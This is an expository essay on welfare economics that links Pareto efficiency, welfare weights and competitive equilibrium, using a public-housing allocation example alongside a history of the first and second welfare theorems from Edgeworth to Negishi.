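# Pareto efficiency, welfare weights and competitive equilibrium in allocation problems with many types

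## The allocation problem and the three descriptions of a good outcome

An allocation problem arises when somebody has to divide a fixed supply of goods among people who all want the better ones. Economists describe a good division in three ways: as one where nobody could gain without someone else losing, as one that maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities, or as one that people would reach by trading at market prices. Under the right conditions, all three descriptions pick out the same divisions.

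Suppose a housing office has 200 flats for 200 households. The flats are identical except for when they become available: 50 are ready now, 100 will be ready in a year and 50 in three years. Half the households live in a shelter they need to leave, and the other half have a year left on their lease. Every household would rather move sooner, but a year's delay hurts those in the shelter far more. In *Who Cares More?*, Ortoleva, Safonov and Yariv (2021) study problems like this one, in which people agree about which goods are better but disagree about how much better. Their leading cases are public housing, medical appointments and school places.

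Suppose these numbers describe how the households feel.

| Utility of a flat | Now | In one year | In three years | No flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent household | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Patient household | 10 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

A *type* is a group of people with the same utility function, and its *mass* is its size. Here there are two types, urgent and patient, each of mass 100. An *allocation* specifies what each type receives, and it is *feasible* if it uses no more than the supply. The office cannot promise 60 flats for today because that exceeds the supply, but leaving ten available flats empty is feasible, though wasteful.

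### What the utility numbers mean

If utility numbers are *ordinal*, they give only a ranking. The two rows of the table are then equivalent, because both types prefer now to one year and one year to three. If the numbers are *cardinal*, the sizes of the gaps also matter, and the first year of delay lowers an urgent household's utility by 7 and a patient one's by 2. *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities* (Gerasimou, 2020) takes a middle position, in which people may be able to say that they prefer a to b more strongly than c to d without being able to put a number on either preference.

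The usual way to give the gaps a meaning is to look at choices between lotteries. A *lottery* is a set of probabilities of receiving each good, and its expected utility is the average of the goods' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. *Decision Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the orthodox view that, under uncertainty, one should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. For example, a household might have to choose between a certain flat in one year and a coin toss between a flat now and a flat in three years. For an urgent household, the toss has an expected utility of (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 and the certain flat has a utility of 3. For a patient household, the figures are 6.5 and 8. The urgent household therefore chooses the toss and the patient household chooses the certain flat, even though both rank the three flats in the same order.

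John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose choices among lotteries satisfy four consistency axioms acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The choices determine that function except for its zero point and its unit, so doubling all the patient household's numbers describes the same choices. Cubing them, to 1,000, 512 and 27, keeps the ranking of the flats but makes the coin toss worth 513.5, slightly more than the certain flat at 512, so the cubed numbers describe a household that would take the gamble.

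### Nobody can gain without someone losing

The obvious fair procedure is a single lottery for all households. Each household has a one-in-four chance of a flat now, a one-in-two chance of a flat in one year and a one-in-four chance of a flat in three years. The expected value is 4.25 for an urgent household and 7.25 for a patient one.

The office can do better with the same flats. It can give every patient household a flat in one year, which uses all 100 of the one-year flats, and give each urgent household an equal chance of a flat now or in three years. This raises patient households to 8 and urgent ones to 5.5. An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if it is feasible and no feasible change makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The common draw is not Pareto efficient, because the second plan makes both types better off. The second plan is Pareto efficient, for a reason explained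 in the planner's calculation below.

The comparison has to be made before anyone draws, because once each household holds a definite flat, no reshuffling can help one household without hurting another. All 200 households rank the flats alike, so whoever moves up pushes somebody down. All of the gain comes from differences in how strongly households prefer some flats to others, which an official who knows only the rankings cannot see.

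### The planner and the weights

Economists often imagine a social planner, an official who knows everything relevant and chooses the allocation. A *welfare weight* is the number by which the planner multiplies a person's or type's utility before adding up the utilities. The *first-best* is the allocation that maximizes this weighted sum when the planner can observe everyone's type, like a housing officer who has read each household's file.

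With equal weights, the planner maximizes total utility by giving patient households the flats where their utility exceeds that of urgent households by the most. The difference is 0 for a flat now, 5 for one in a year and 2 for one in three years, so patient households get the one-year flats. There are 100 of these, enough for all the patient households. This is the second plan, and its total utility is 100 × 8 + 100 × 5.5 = 1,350, compared with 1,150 for the common draw.

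The planner makes the same choice as under equal weights whenever the weight on a patient household is between 0.4 and 3.5 times the weight on an urgent one. Above 3.5, patient households take all the flats that are ready now and half of the one-year flats. Below 0.4, urgent households take those instead.

Gottlieb (2022) points out in *General Equilibrium Theory* that a weight has meaning only relative to the scale of the utility it multiplies. Doubling one person's utility numbers and halving that person's weight leaves the planner's choice unchanged. A weight of 2 therefore does not by itself show that the planner cares twice as much about anybody, and comparing weights across people requires first deciding how to compare their utilities. Economists also infer the weights that would explain an observed allocation. A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course does this for households in Indian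 villages, where efficient risk sharing would have given higher weights to the households that consume more on average.

### The market

An *endowment* is what a person owns before trade, either goods, such as a stallholder's stock in the morning, or a budget to spend, such as a shopper's cash. A *price* is what one unit of a good costs. A *competitive equilibrium* consists of prices and an allocation such that everyone gets the best they can afford and demand equals supply. Everyone takes the prices as fixed, as shoppers do in a supermarket.

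Law or ethics often forbids charging money for public housing, so suppose each household instead gets one token that can only be spent on housing. A flat now costs 2 tokens, a flat in one year costs 1, and a flat in three years is free. Households can also buy probabilities, so an even chance of a flat now costs 1 token. A patient household spends its token on a certain flat in one year. An urgent household buys an even chance of a flat now and otherwise gets a free flat in three years. Total demand is 50 flats now, 100 in one year and 50 in three years, which equals the supply and gives the same allocation as the second plan.

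A household's share in the common draw is also worth one token at these prices, since a quarter of 2 plus half of 1 is 1. So the households could have started from the common draw and traded their chances with each other. Ortoleva and colleagues observe that an office can compute the trades itself once people have reported their types, so no one needs to open an actual exchange.

Different budgets lead to different allocations. The table compares the common draw with three efficient allocations. Prices are in tokens for flats available now, in one year and in three years.

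| Patient households get | Urgent households get | Expected utility (patient, urgent) | Total at equal weights | Patient weight ÷ urgent weight | Prices | Budgets (patient, urgent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The common draw | The common draw | 7.25, 4.25 | 1,150 | none works | none work | none work |
| One year | Half now, half three years | 8, 5.5 | 1,350 | 0.4 to 3.5 | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Half now, half one year | Half one year, half three years | 9, 2 | 1,100 | 3.5 or more | 5, 1, 0 | 3, 0.5 |
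| Half one year, half three years | Half now, half one year | 5.5, 6.5 | 1,200 | 0.4 or less | 5, 1, 0 | 0.5, 3 |

The *utility possibility set* is the set of all utility combinations that feasible allocations can produce. The common draw lies in its interior, and the other three rows are corners on its upper edge. The edge is straight between neighbouring corners, and the points along it, which come from mixing the two corner allocations, are also efficient. Each of these points maximizes the weighted sum of utilities at only one ratio of weights, which is 3.5 on one stretch and 0.4 on the other.

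### The equivalence, and the word "some"

Now let there be any finite number N of types. Write $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ for a feasible allocation, $\mu_i$ for the mass of type i and $V_i(x_i)$ for the expected utility that a member of type i gets from the lottery $x_i$. The equivalence is that these three statements hold of the same allocations:

1. x is Pareto efficient: no feasible y has $V_i(y_i) \ge V_i(x_i)$ for every type i and $V_i(y_i) > V_i(x_i)$ for at least one.
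2. For some weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_N$, all strictly positive, x maximizes $\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i \mu_i V_i(x_i)$ over all feasible allocations.
3. For some endowments, there are prices at which x is a competitive equilibrium.

Ortoleva and colleagues prove that the first two statements coincide when types rank goods alike and their intensity of preference differs in an orderly way. They use the third statement to explain why. In other settings, each link between the statements needs its own conditions.

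The equivalence starts with an efficient allocation and finds some weights and some endowments that fit it. These need not be weights that anybody has defended or endowments that people actually have. For the third row of the table, the weights count a patient household at least three and a half times as much as an urgent one, and the budgets give it six times as many tokens. Neither fact is a reason to choose that row. Li notes in *Welfare Theorems* that an efficient allocation need not be a market equilibrium from the endowments people start with, and that reaching it may require transfers first.

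So the equivalence does not rank efficient allocations, or imply that every efficient allocation is better than every inefficient one. At equal weights, the inefficient common draw scores 1,150 and the efficient third row scores 1,100. Urgent households would much prefer the draw, which gives them 4.25 rather than 2. Gottlieb gives the extreme case, in which one person consumes everything. This allocation can be efficient, but everyone else would prefer an inefficient one that left them with something.

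### Two directions with short proofs

*A maximum with positive weights is efficient.* Suppose x maximizes the weighted sum and some feasible y makes one type better off and none worse off. Then $V_i(y_i) \ge V_i(x_i)$ for every i, with a strict inequality somewhere. Multiply each inequality by $\alpha_i \mu_i$, which is positive, and add them up:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i \mu_i V_i(y_i) > \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i \mu_i V_i(x_i).$$

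Then x would not be the maximum, which contradicts our assumption, so no such y exists. The second plan for the flats is therefore efficient, because it maximizes the total at equal weights.

The weights have to be strictly positive. A planner who put zero weight on urgent households would house the patient ones as well as possible and then have no reason to hand out the remaining 100 flats. Leaving them empty would maximize that planner's total but would be inefficient.

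*A competitive equilibrium is efficient when people always want more.* This is the first welfare theorem. Let person i start with the endowment $e_i$, let the prices p and the allocation x form an equilibrium, and suppose some other allocation y makes Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's bundle in y must cost more than her endowment is worth, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's bundle in y must cost at least as much as that person's endowment. If Bob's cost less, he could have bought it and used the change for a little more of everything. That would have left him better off than he is under x, yet x gave him the best he could afford. Adding up over all the people gives

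$$p \cdot \sum_i y_i > p \cdot \sum_i e_i.$$

The bundles in y together cost more than everything in the economy is worth. So y uses more of some good than exists, and it is not feasible.

In the proof, Li assumes that more of every good is better. Gottlieb makes the weaker assumption that close to any bundle there is another that the person likes more. The argument needs a small adjustment for the flats, because nobody wants two. Here "more" means a better chance of an earlier flat, which a household with a spare fraction of a token can always buy unless it can already afford a flat now for certain. No household can do so at the budgets and prices in the table. If one could and had tokens left over, it would have no use for them, and the step about Bob would fail.

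The definition of equilibrium also assumes that everyone takes prices as given and that everything that affects anyone's utility has a price. Gottlieb's example of a missing price is a neighbour's music. If the music bothers you and there is no market for quiet, the theorem does not apply.

These directions are easy because neither proof assumes anything about the shape of the utility functions except that people want more. The converses start from an efficient allocation and must find weights or prices that fit it, which may not exist. For markets, the standard theorem requires convex preferences, which roughly means that people prefer mixtures to extremes. For weights, *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that even when the utility possibility set is closed and convex, some efficient allocations do not maximize any weighted sum of utilities with strictly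 positive weights.

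## 1881 to 1954: From tangent curves to the second welfare theorem

The search for prices that fit an efficient allocation began with a study of bargaining between two people. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the Irish economist Francis Edgeworth argued that two traders stop bargaining once every small step that raises one person's utility lowers the other's. He called the set of such stopping points the *contract curve*.

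Suppose Ann and Bob have 12 kilos of rice and 12 kilos of beans between them. With x kilos of rice and y kilos of beans, Ann's utility is xy and Bob's is x²y, so Bob cares relatively more about rice. A person's *marginal rate of substitution* is the amount of beans that would just make up for losing a little rice, per kilo of rice lost. It is y/x for Ann and 2y/x for Bob. If they split everything equally, the rates are 1 and 2, so both can gain by trading. For example, if Ann gives Bob 1 kilo of rice for 1.5 kilos of beans, her utility rises from 36 to 37.5 and his from 216 to 220.5.

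They can both keep gaining until the rates are equal. If Ann has x kilos of rice and y of beans, the rates are equal when y/x = 2(12 − y)/(12 − x), so the contract curve is y = 24x/(12 + x). At one point on the curve, Ann has 4 kilos of rice and 6 of beans, Bob has 8 and 6, and both rates are 1.5.

Calculus gives the same condition for any smooth utility functions $u_A$ and $u_B$, provided that both people hold some of each good. Hold Bob's utility at some level and make Ann's as high as possible. At the maximum there is a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, for which

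$$\frac{\partial u_A}{\partial x} = \lambda\,\frac{\partial u_B}{\partial x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\partial u_A}{\partial y} = \lambda\,\frac{\partial u_B}{\partial y}.$$

Dividing one equation by the other removes λ and leaves Ann's marginal rate of substitution equal to Bob's. (The multiplier itself acts as a welfare weight on Bob, which Takashi Negishi connected to market wealth in 1960.)

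A market can produce the same equality without any bargaining. Suppose rice costs 3 a kilo and beans cost 2. A shopper buys more rice as long as a kilo is worth more than 1.5 kilos of beans to her, and less if it is worth less, so she ends with a rate of 1.5. If Ann has 24 to spend and Bob has 36, which is what their bundles cost, Ann buys 4 kilos of rice and 6 of beans, and Bob buys 8 and 6. On a graph, a person's *indifference curve* joins the bundles they like equally, and the *price line* joins bundles that cost the same. At this allocation, a single price line touches both people's indifference curves.

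### From Pareto to Samuelson

Edgeworth described equilibrium as a maximum of the traders' combined pleasure, subject to conditions. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto dropped the combined total. In his *Manuale* (1906), he defined an optimum as a position from which no small move makes everyone better off, and argued that competitive exchange leads to one. He thought a rigorous proof needed mathematics and supplied a 32-page appendix, which the American economist Paul Samuelson later found hard to follow. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell thought the result was almost self-evident, because people who could gain from further exchange would have kept exchanging. This is a good reason to expect bargainers to end up on the contract curve, but it does not explain why people who only respond to posted prices should end up there too.

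Pareto also sketched the converse. He imagined a collectivist state that first decides how much each person should have and then lets people exchange as they would under free competition. His associate Enrico Barone argued in 1908 that, at given prices, competition maximizes the money value of an economy's output, though he did not show that the market's prices were the right ones.

Abba Lerner restated the tangency condition in 1934 and added a matching condition for production. He also noticed that the indifference curves do not have to be smooth, since two curves can touch at a corner. Oskar Lange derived the conditions with Lagrange multipliers in 1942 and paired a result about markets with one about distribution. Samuelson, who credited the main ideas to Abram Bergson, then brought the result about distribution close to its modern form. He argued that lump-sum taxes and payments are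 enough to reach whatever distribution a society's ethical judgments favour. A lump-sum payment does not depend on what a person buys or sells, so it does not distort prices. But a planner who cannot see people's types may not know whom to tax.

The rice and beans example shows why the transfers matter. At prices of 3 and 2, half of everything is worth 30. If Ann and Bob each own half, Ann has to transfer 6 of her wealth to Bob for the market to reach the allocation above. Without the transfer, the market settles at prices in the ratio 7 to 5, and Ann gets about 5.1 kilos of rice and 7.2 of beans. This allocation is also efficient, but at a different point on the contract curve. More generally, Hammond (1997) explains in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure* that in smooth economies, a fixed distribution of wealth typically leads to a finite number of equilibria, whereas the efficient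 allocations among n people typically form a set of n − 1 dimensions.

### Where tangency fails

The calculus argument assumes that everyone can give up a little of every good. This assumption fails in the housing office's second plan, where patient households get all the one-year flats and urgent households get an even chance of a flat now or in three years. Compared with a three-year flat, which costs no tokens, a flat now is worth 9 more to an urgent household and a one-year flat is worth 2 more, so the household would give up as much as 4.5 percentage points of its chance of a one-year flat for one more point of chance of a flat now. For a patient household, the gains are 7 and 5, so it would give up only 1.4 points.

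The plan is efficient even though the rates are far apart. To exploit the difference, urgent households would have to trade chances of one-year flats for patient households' chances of flats now, and neither group has any of what it would have to give. At such a *corner*, where someone holds none of a good, efficiency only requires that nobody can make the trades that the different rates would favour. Prices can still support the allocation, although a planner who looked for them by equating marginal rates would have found none. The token price of a flat now was twice that of a one-year flat, and any ratio between 1.4 and 4.5 would also have worked if budgets were adjusted to match.

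Tangency is also misleading when people prefer extremes to mixtures. Suppose there are four units each of x and y. Cleo's utility is x² + y², so she would rather have two units of one good than one of each. Dan can only use the goods in pairs, like left and right shoes, so his utility is the smaller of his two quantities. If Cleo has one unit of each good and Dan has three of each, the allocation is efficient, because Dan needs at least three of each to be as well off, which leaves Cleo with at most one of each.

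At equal prices, the price line through Cleo's bundle touches her indifference curve, as the calculus requires. But her bundle is the worst one on that line. It gives her a utility of 2, and for the same money she could buy two units of x and get 4. At unequal prices she could buy more than two units of the cheaper good, so no prices would make her choose one of each. With *convex preferences*, any mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of the two, which rules out tastes like Cleo's.

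### The separation proof

In the summer of 1950, Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu independently replaced the calculus with the geometry of convex sets. Arrow wanted to cover corner solutions, and Debreu wanted to allow indifference curves with kinks. As Debreu (1983) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode*, Arrow presented his version at a statistics symposium in Berkeley and Debreu his at a meeting of the Econometric Society at Harvard. Both papers appeared in 1951. In *The Coefficient of Resource Utilization* (Debreu, 1951), Debreu needed the prices that go with efficient allocations to value how much an economy loses by being away from an optimum.

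The proof below follows Border's *The Second Welfare Theorem* (2001) but leaves out firms at first. Let $\hat{x}_i$ be person i's bundle in an efficient allocation. These bundles add up to the total supply, ω. Everyone has convex preferences, and near any bundle there is another that the person likes more.

1. *Add up the better bundles.* Let $P_i$ be the set of bundles that person i strictly prefers to $\hat{x}_i$. Pick one bundle from each person's set and add them up. Let S be the set of all totals that one can reach in this way. A stock of goods is in S if somebody could divide it so that everyone is better off than in the original allocation.

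2. *Show that S is convex.* A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If Ann prefers two bundles to her own, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as the worse one, so she also prefers the mixture to her own. Each $P_i$ is therefore convex. Now take two totals in S and mix them, say half and half. This is the same as giving each person half of one better bundle and half of another. Everyone is still better off, so the mixture is in S.

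3. *Show that S excludes the total supply.* If ω were in S, somebody could divide the existing goods so that everyone was better off, and the allocation would not be efficient.

4. *Separate the two.* If a point lies outside a convex set, a hyperplane through the point has the whole set on one side of it, though the set may touch it. With two goods a hyperplane is a straight line, and with three it is a plane. In symbols, there are coefficients $p = (p_1, p_2, \dots)$, not all zero, such that

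$$p \cdot z \ge p \cdot \omega \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in } S.$$

5. *Read the coefficients as prices.* Then $p \cdot z$ is the cost of the stock z, and every stock that could make everyone better off costs at least as much as the goods that exist. If nobody minds having more of a good, its price cannot be negative. Adding more of it to a stock in S would leave the stock in S, while its cost fell without limit.

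6. *Go from the total to each person.* Suppose Ann prefers some bundle a to her own. Give her a, and give everyone else a bundle that is only very slightly better than the one they have. The total is in S, so it costs at least $p \cdot \omega$. Now let the other people's improvements shrink towards zero. In the limit, a plus everyone else's original bundles costs at least as much as all the original bundles together. Subtracting the other people's bundles from both sides leaves $p \cdot a \ge p \cdot \hat{x}_{\text{Ann}}$. The same holds for Bob and everyone else.

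7. *Set each person's wealth.* Let person i have $w_i = p \cdot \hat{x}_i$ to spend. These amounts add up to the value of the total supply, so the transfers balance.

For the rice and beans, the hyperplane is the line of stocks that cost 60 at prices of 3 and 2. A stock of 14 kilos of rice and 8 of beans costs 58, so it cannot be in S. We can therefore tell from the two prices, without trying any divisions, that no division of this stock would leave both Ann and Bob better off than they are with the original 24 kilos.

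The proof uses no derivatives, so it still works with kinks and corners. It also covers any number of people, since each person adds one convex set to the sum. To include firms, Border replaces the point ω with the set of all totals that firms could produce. If this set is also convex, the hyperplane separates the two sets, and every firm maximizes its profit at the same prices.

Convexity in production can fail for ordinary reasons. In Hammond's example, a firm must pay a fixed cost before it can produce anything. Its output may be part of an efficient allocation, but at the prices given by the tangent there, the firm makes a loss and would do better to close. Harold Hotelling had raised the same problem for natural monopolies in the 1930s, arguing that some worthwhile projects could never recover their fixed costs by charging the cost of one more unit.

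Debreu combined the two 1951 papers in *Valuation equilibrium and Pareto optimum* (1954, republished in 2013). He weakened several assumptions and extended the results to spaces with infinitely many goods. He needed this extension for economies without a final date, because rice this year and rice next year count as different goods. Also in 1954, Arrow and Debreu published a proof that, under suitable conditions, an equilibrium exists for the endowments people start with. The second welfare theorem does not establish this, because its proof chooses the wealth to fit the allocation. It also does not guarantee that a market will reach the allocation once people have the right wealth. Hammond notes that the same distribution of wealth may have other equilibria, some much worse, and that the intended one may be unstable.

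### From the cheapest bundle to the best one

Step 6 shows only that a bundle Ann prefers costs *at least* as much as hers. In a competitive equilibrium it has to cost *more*, as in the proof of the first welfare theorem. So far, the prices only guarantee a *quasi-equilibrium*, in which each person's bundle is the cheapest way to be at least as well off as they are, but may not be the best bundle they can afford. The University of Pittsburgh's lecture slides *Second Welfare Theorem* (2018) state the theorem for quasi-equilibria for this reason.

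The gap usually closes if the person could also live on a cheaper bundle. Suppose Ann has 24 to spend and prefers some bundle z, which costs exactly 24, to the one she has, but could also live on a bundle c that costs less, such as nothing at all. A mixture of 99% of z and 1% of c costs less than 24 (23.76 if c costs nothing). If 1% of c makes the mixture no better than what she has, the share of c can be a thousandth or a millionth. When her preferences are *continuous*, meaning that a small enough change in a bundle cannot reverse a strict preference, some such mixture is still better than what she has. But step 6 ruled out any better bundle that costs less than 24. So no bundle she prefers can cost exactly 24, and her original bundle is the best one she can afford.

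The argument requires continuous preferences, and Hammond gives an example where they are not continuous. Someone always prefers the bundle with more x, and considers y only when two bundles have the same amount of x. If x has a price of 1 and y is free, this person's bundle is the cheapest way to be at least as well off, and cheaper bundles exist. But another unit of y is always an improvement and costs nothing, so no affordable bundle is best. Mixing in a cheaper bundle does not help here, because any loss of x makes the person worse off, however much y comes with it.

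The argument also assumes that if Ann can consume z and c, she can consume any mixture of the two. Lotteries over flats meet this condition. At the token prices and budgets in the earlier table, every household has at least half a token and a three-year flat is free, so everyone has a cheaper bundle and the quasi-equilibria are equilibria.

### Arrow's exceptional case

Sometimes a person has no cheaper bundle, as in an example from Arrow's 1951 paper that economists now call his exceptional case. Hammond draws a two-person version. Suppose there is one unit each of x and y. Ann's utility is now y + √x, and she holds all of y. Bob now cares only about x, and he holds all of it.

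The allocation is efficient. Bob already has all the x there is, so nothing can make him better off. Ann has all the y, so she could only gain by getting some x, which Bob would lose. Both people have convex and continuous preferences. Yet every pair of prices fails:

- *Both prices are positive.* Suppose y costs r times as much as x. If Ann sells a small amount s of y, she can buy rs of x. She loses s and gains √(rs), so she comes out ahead whenever s is less than r. Even if x costs 100 times as much as y, she gains by selling 0.0025 of y and buying 0.000025 of x, because the square root of 0.000025 is 0.005. She always wants some x, but Bob has all of it and would not sell any.
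- *The price of x is zero.* Bob wants an unlimited amount of x.
- *The price of y is zero and that of x is positive.* Ann has nothing to spend, but y is free and she wants an unlimited amount of it.

Negative prices are no better, since people would be earning money by taking goods.

The separation proof still works in this economy and gives prices of 1 for x and 0 for y. To make Bob better off, a stock must contain more than one unit of x. If it contains 1 + δ units, Bob needs only a tiny part of the extra δ, and the rest can go to Ann, who is then better off with a little more than 1 − √δ of y. With x on the horizontal axis, the edge of S therefore leaves the point (1, 1) straight downwards, since √δ has infinite slope at zero. Only a vertical line through (1, 1) keeps all of S on one side, and a vertical line means that the price of y is zero.

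At these prices Ann's wealth is zero. Everything she prefers costs at least that much, so she satisfies the condition for a quasi-equilibrium, but only because no bundle costs less than zero. Bob, who has 1 to spend and could spend less, does get the best bundle he can afford.

The trouble disappears as soon as Ann holds any x. In each of the first three rows below, she holds all of y and a little x, and Bob holds the rest of x. All four allocations are efficient.

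| x held by Ann | Price of x ÷ price of y | Ann's share of total wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 17.5% |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 2.0% |
| 0 | none works | none works |

The price ratio in each row is Ann's marginal rate of substitution, 1/(2√x). As her x shrinks to zero, the ratio grows without bound and her share of total wealth goes to zero. Arrow's allocation is the limit of these equilibria but is not itself an equilibrium.

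A standard way to exclude such cases is to assume that everyone holds a positive amount of every good. Hammond considers this far too strong. If one person has no use for a good that another wants, no efficient allocation leaves any of it with the first person, so the assumption would exclude every efficient allocation. Hammond proposes instead to exclude what he calls *oligarchic* allocations. A group is an oligarchy if it already has so much that nothing the other people own could make all of its members better off. In Arrow's case, Bob is an oligarchy of one, because Ann owns only y.

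The condition guarantees that if one person could live on a cheaper bundle, everyone could. As long as the economy has room to trade every good in both directions, at least one person could live on a cheaper bundle than their current one. By the mixing argument, anything that person strictly prefers costs strictly more. If that person is not an oligarchy, some feasible reallocation would make them better off. Their new bundle would cost more, but the total value of all the bundles could not rise, so someone else would have to get a bundle that costs less than their current one. This second person could therefore live on a cheaper bundle too. Applying the same reasoning to these two people shows that a third could as well, and so on until everyone is included. Under this condition, all the quasi-equilibria from the separation proof are therefore equilibria.

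### Large numbers in place of convex preferences

The second welfare theorem failed in the two-person economy because Cleo would rather have two units of one good than one of each. Suppose instead that there are two people with her tastes, two with Dan's, and twice the goods. If each Cleo has one unit of each good, as before, they can trade so that one has both their units of x and the other has both their units of y. This raises each Cleo's utility from 2 to 4 and leaves the Dans unaffected, so the allocation that no prices could support is no longer efficient.

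The new allocation does have prices. If x and y both cost 1 and each Cleo has 2 to spend, she is indifferent between two units of x and two of y, and prefers either to any mixture. One Cleo can buy x and the other y, while each Dan spends 6 on three pairs. With an odd number of Cleos, the market does not quite clear. If there are 101, 51 might buy x and 50 buy y, so they want 102 units of x and 100 of y when 101 of each are available to them. The mismatch is never more than one unit of each good, which hardly matters among a million people.

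Robert Aumann removed it altogether in 1964 by modelling the population as a continuum, like the points on a line, in which each person is negligible. Karl Vind pointed out in the same year that the right tool was a 1940 theorem by the Soviet mathematician Alexey Lyapunov. The theorem implies that the set S is convex even if nobody's preferences are.

To see how, take two plans, f and g, each of which gives everyone a bundle they prefer to their current one. Let their totals be F and G. For the separation proof, S has to contain every mixture λF + (1 − λ)G, where λ is between 0 and 1. With convex preferences, one could give each person a mixture of their two bundles. Cleo would object to this. In a continuum, Lyapunov's theorem guarantees that there is a group of people who account for exactly the share λ of every good in F and also the share λ of every good in G. Give the people in this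 group their bundles from f, and everyone else their bundles from g. The total is

$$\lambda F + (1-\lambda)G,$$

and everyone has a whole bundle that they prefer to their current one. The mixing takes place across the population, so no individual has to like mixtures. Steps 3 to 7 of the separation proof then go through much as before, with sums over people replaced by integrals.

Aumann was working on Edgeworth's problem. Edgeworth had shown, for two goods and equal numbers of two types of trader, that bargaining outcomes get closer to competitive equilibria as the number of traders grows. The modern version of these outcomes is the *core*, the set of allocations that no group could improve on by withdrawing and trading their endowments among themselves. Debreu and Herbert Scarf extended Edgeworth's result in 1963 to any number of goods and types, again using a supporting hyperplane. Aumann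 proved that in a continuum the core and the set of competitive equilibria are the same. In his lecture, Debreu describes Werner Hildenbrand's 1974 book as the culmination of the literature that followed. Lloyd Shapley showed that the core of a finite economy can converge arbitrarily slowly as the economy grows, but Debreu proved in 1975 that, in well-behaved economies with equal numbers of each type, its distance to the equilibria is usually of the order of one divided by the number of people.

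Hammond (2004), in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, finds that virtually none of the standard results for a continuum of people require convex preferences, but the argument from cheaper bundles can still fail if people cannot physically consume mixtures. Suppose a house costs exactly what a buyer has to spend, and no lotteries over houses are available. The buyer could live without a house, which is cheaper, but cannot buy 99% of one, so the mixture that the argument requires does not exist, however many other buyers there are. For goods like these, Hammond notes, economists usually need a further assumption of "dispersion", which is roughly that people differ enough for only a negligible fraction of them to be exactly at such a threshold.

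## 1960: Negishi connects welfare weights to market wealth

To prove the second welfare theorem, Arrow and Debreu separated sets of goods with a hyperplane whose coefficients were prices. Separating sets of utilities instead gives welfare weights, one for each person. In 1960, the Japanese economist Takashi Negishi showed that in a competitive equilibrium, a person's weight is one divided by the extra utility they would get from one more unit of wealth at the equilibrium prices.

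### Weights from a hyperplane

Suppose every utility function is *concave*, meaning that a mixture of two bundles gives at least the same mixture of their utilities. If one allocation gives Ann and Bob utilities of 2 and 6, and another gives them 4 and 2, then giving each person half of each of their two bundles yields utilities of at least 3 and 4. So the utility possibility set is convex if we also count every combination of utilities below a possible one.

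Let $\bar{u}$ be the utilities at an efficient allocation. The set contains no point where everyone is better off than at $\bar{u}$, so there is a hyperplane through $\bar{u}$ with the whole set on one side. In symbols, there are weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_N$, not all zero, such that

$$\sum_i \alpha_i u_i \le \sum_i \alpha_i \bar{u}_i \quad \text{for every possible } u.$$

None of the weights can be negative. If Ann's were, lowering her utility and leaving everyone else's unchanged would raise the weighted sum. A weight can be zero, and some efficient points don't maximize the sum for any strictly positive weights. Border (2019), in *The welfare theorems and the core of an economy*, rules out zero weights when everyone wants more of every good and holds some of every good. Under these conditions, if Ann's weight were zero, the planner could raise the sum by giving her whole bundle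 to someone with a positive weight.

Concavity is a stronger requirement than convex preferences, and the difference matters in the rice and beans example. Ann's utility was xy and Bob's was x²y, and at the efficient allocation Ann had 4 kilos of rice and 6 of beans while Bob had 8 and 6. Another kilo of rice would raise Ann's utility by about 6 and Bob's by about 96, and another kilo of beans would raise them by about 4 and 64. To choose this allocation, a planner would therefore have to weight Ann's utility 16 times as much as Bob's. The weighted sum would then be 16 × 24 + 384 = 768. But giving everything to Ann would raise it to 16 × 144 = 2,304, so no weights lead a planner to choose the efficient allocation.

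Taking logarithms solves the problem. If Ann's utility is ln x + ln y and Bob's is 2 ln x + ln y, both rank all bundles as before, but their utility functions are now concave. The planner chooses the same allocation with *equal* weights, because there each person's marginal utility is 1/4 per kilo of rice and 1/6 per kilo of beans. Negishi assumed that every utility function is concave or becomes concave after such a relabelling. No relabelling is necessary for lotteries, because expected utility is already concave in the probabilities.

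### The planner and the shopper

Suppose the planner has chosen the best allocation for some set of weights. Let $p_j$ be the amount by which the weighted sum would rise if there were one more unit of good j. If person i holds some of good j, then

$$\alpha_i \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_{ij}} = p_j.$$

Otherwise the planner could raise the sum by moving a little of the good towards that person or away from them. Now suppose instead that person i is shopping at the prices $p_j$. A shopper spends money until the last unit of it buys the same extra utility whichever good they spend it on, so

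$$\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_{ij}} = \lambda_i\, p_j.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the person's *marginal utility of wealth*, which is the extra utility they would get from one more unit of money. Putting the two conditions together gives

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}.$$

The planner's multipliers therefore work as market prices, and people for whom more money would make little difference have large weights.

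Border uses these multipliers to prove the second welfare theorem without derivatives. When utilities are concave, the planner's allocation also maximizes the weighted sum of utilities minus the cost of all the bundles at the prices p. This expression has a separate term for each person, and nobody's bundle affects anyone else's term. Each term must therefore be at its own maximum, so for any other bundle z,

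$$\alpha_i u_i(z) - p \cdot z \le \alpha_i u_i(x_i) - p \cdot x_i.$$

If z costs no more than $x_i$, then $\alpha_i u_i(z) \le \alpha_i u_i(x_i)$. Dividing by the weight shows that z is no better than $x_i$, so $x_i$ is the best bundle the person can afford. The division requires a positive weight, which replaces the cheaper bundle used in the separation proof.

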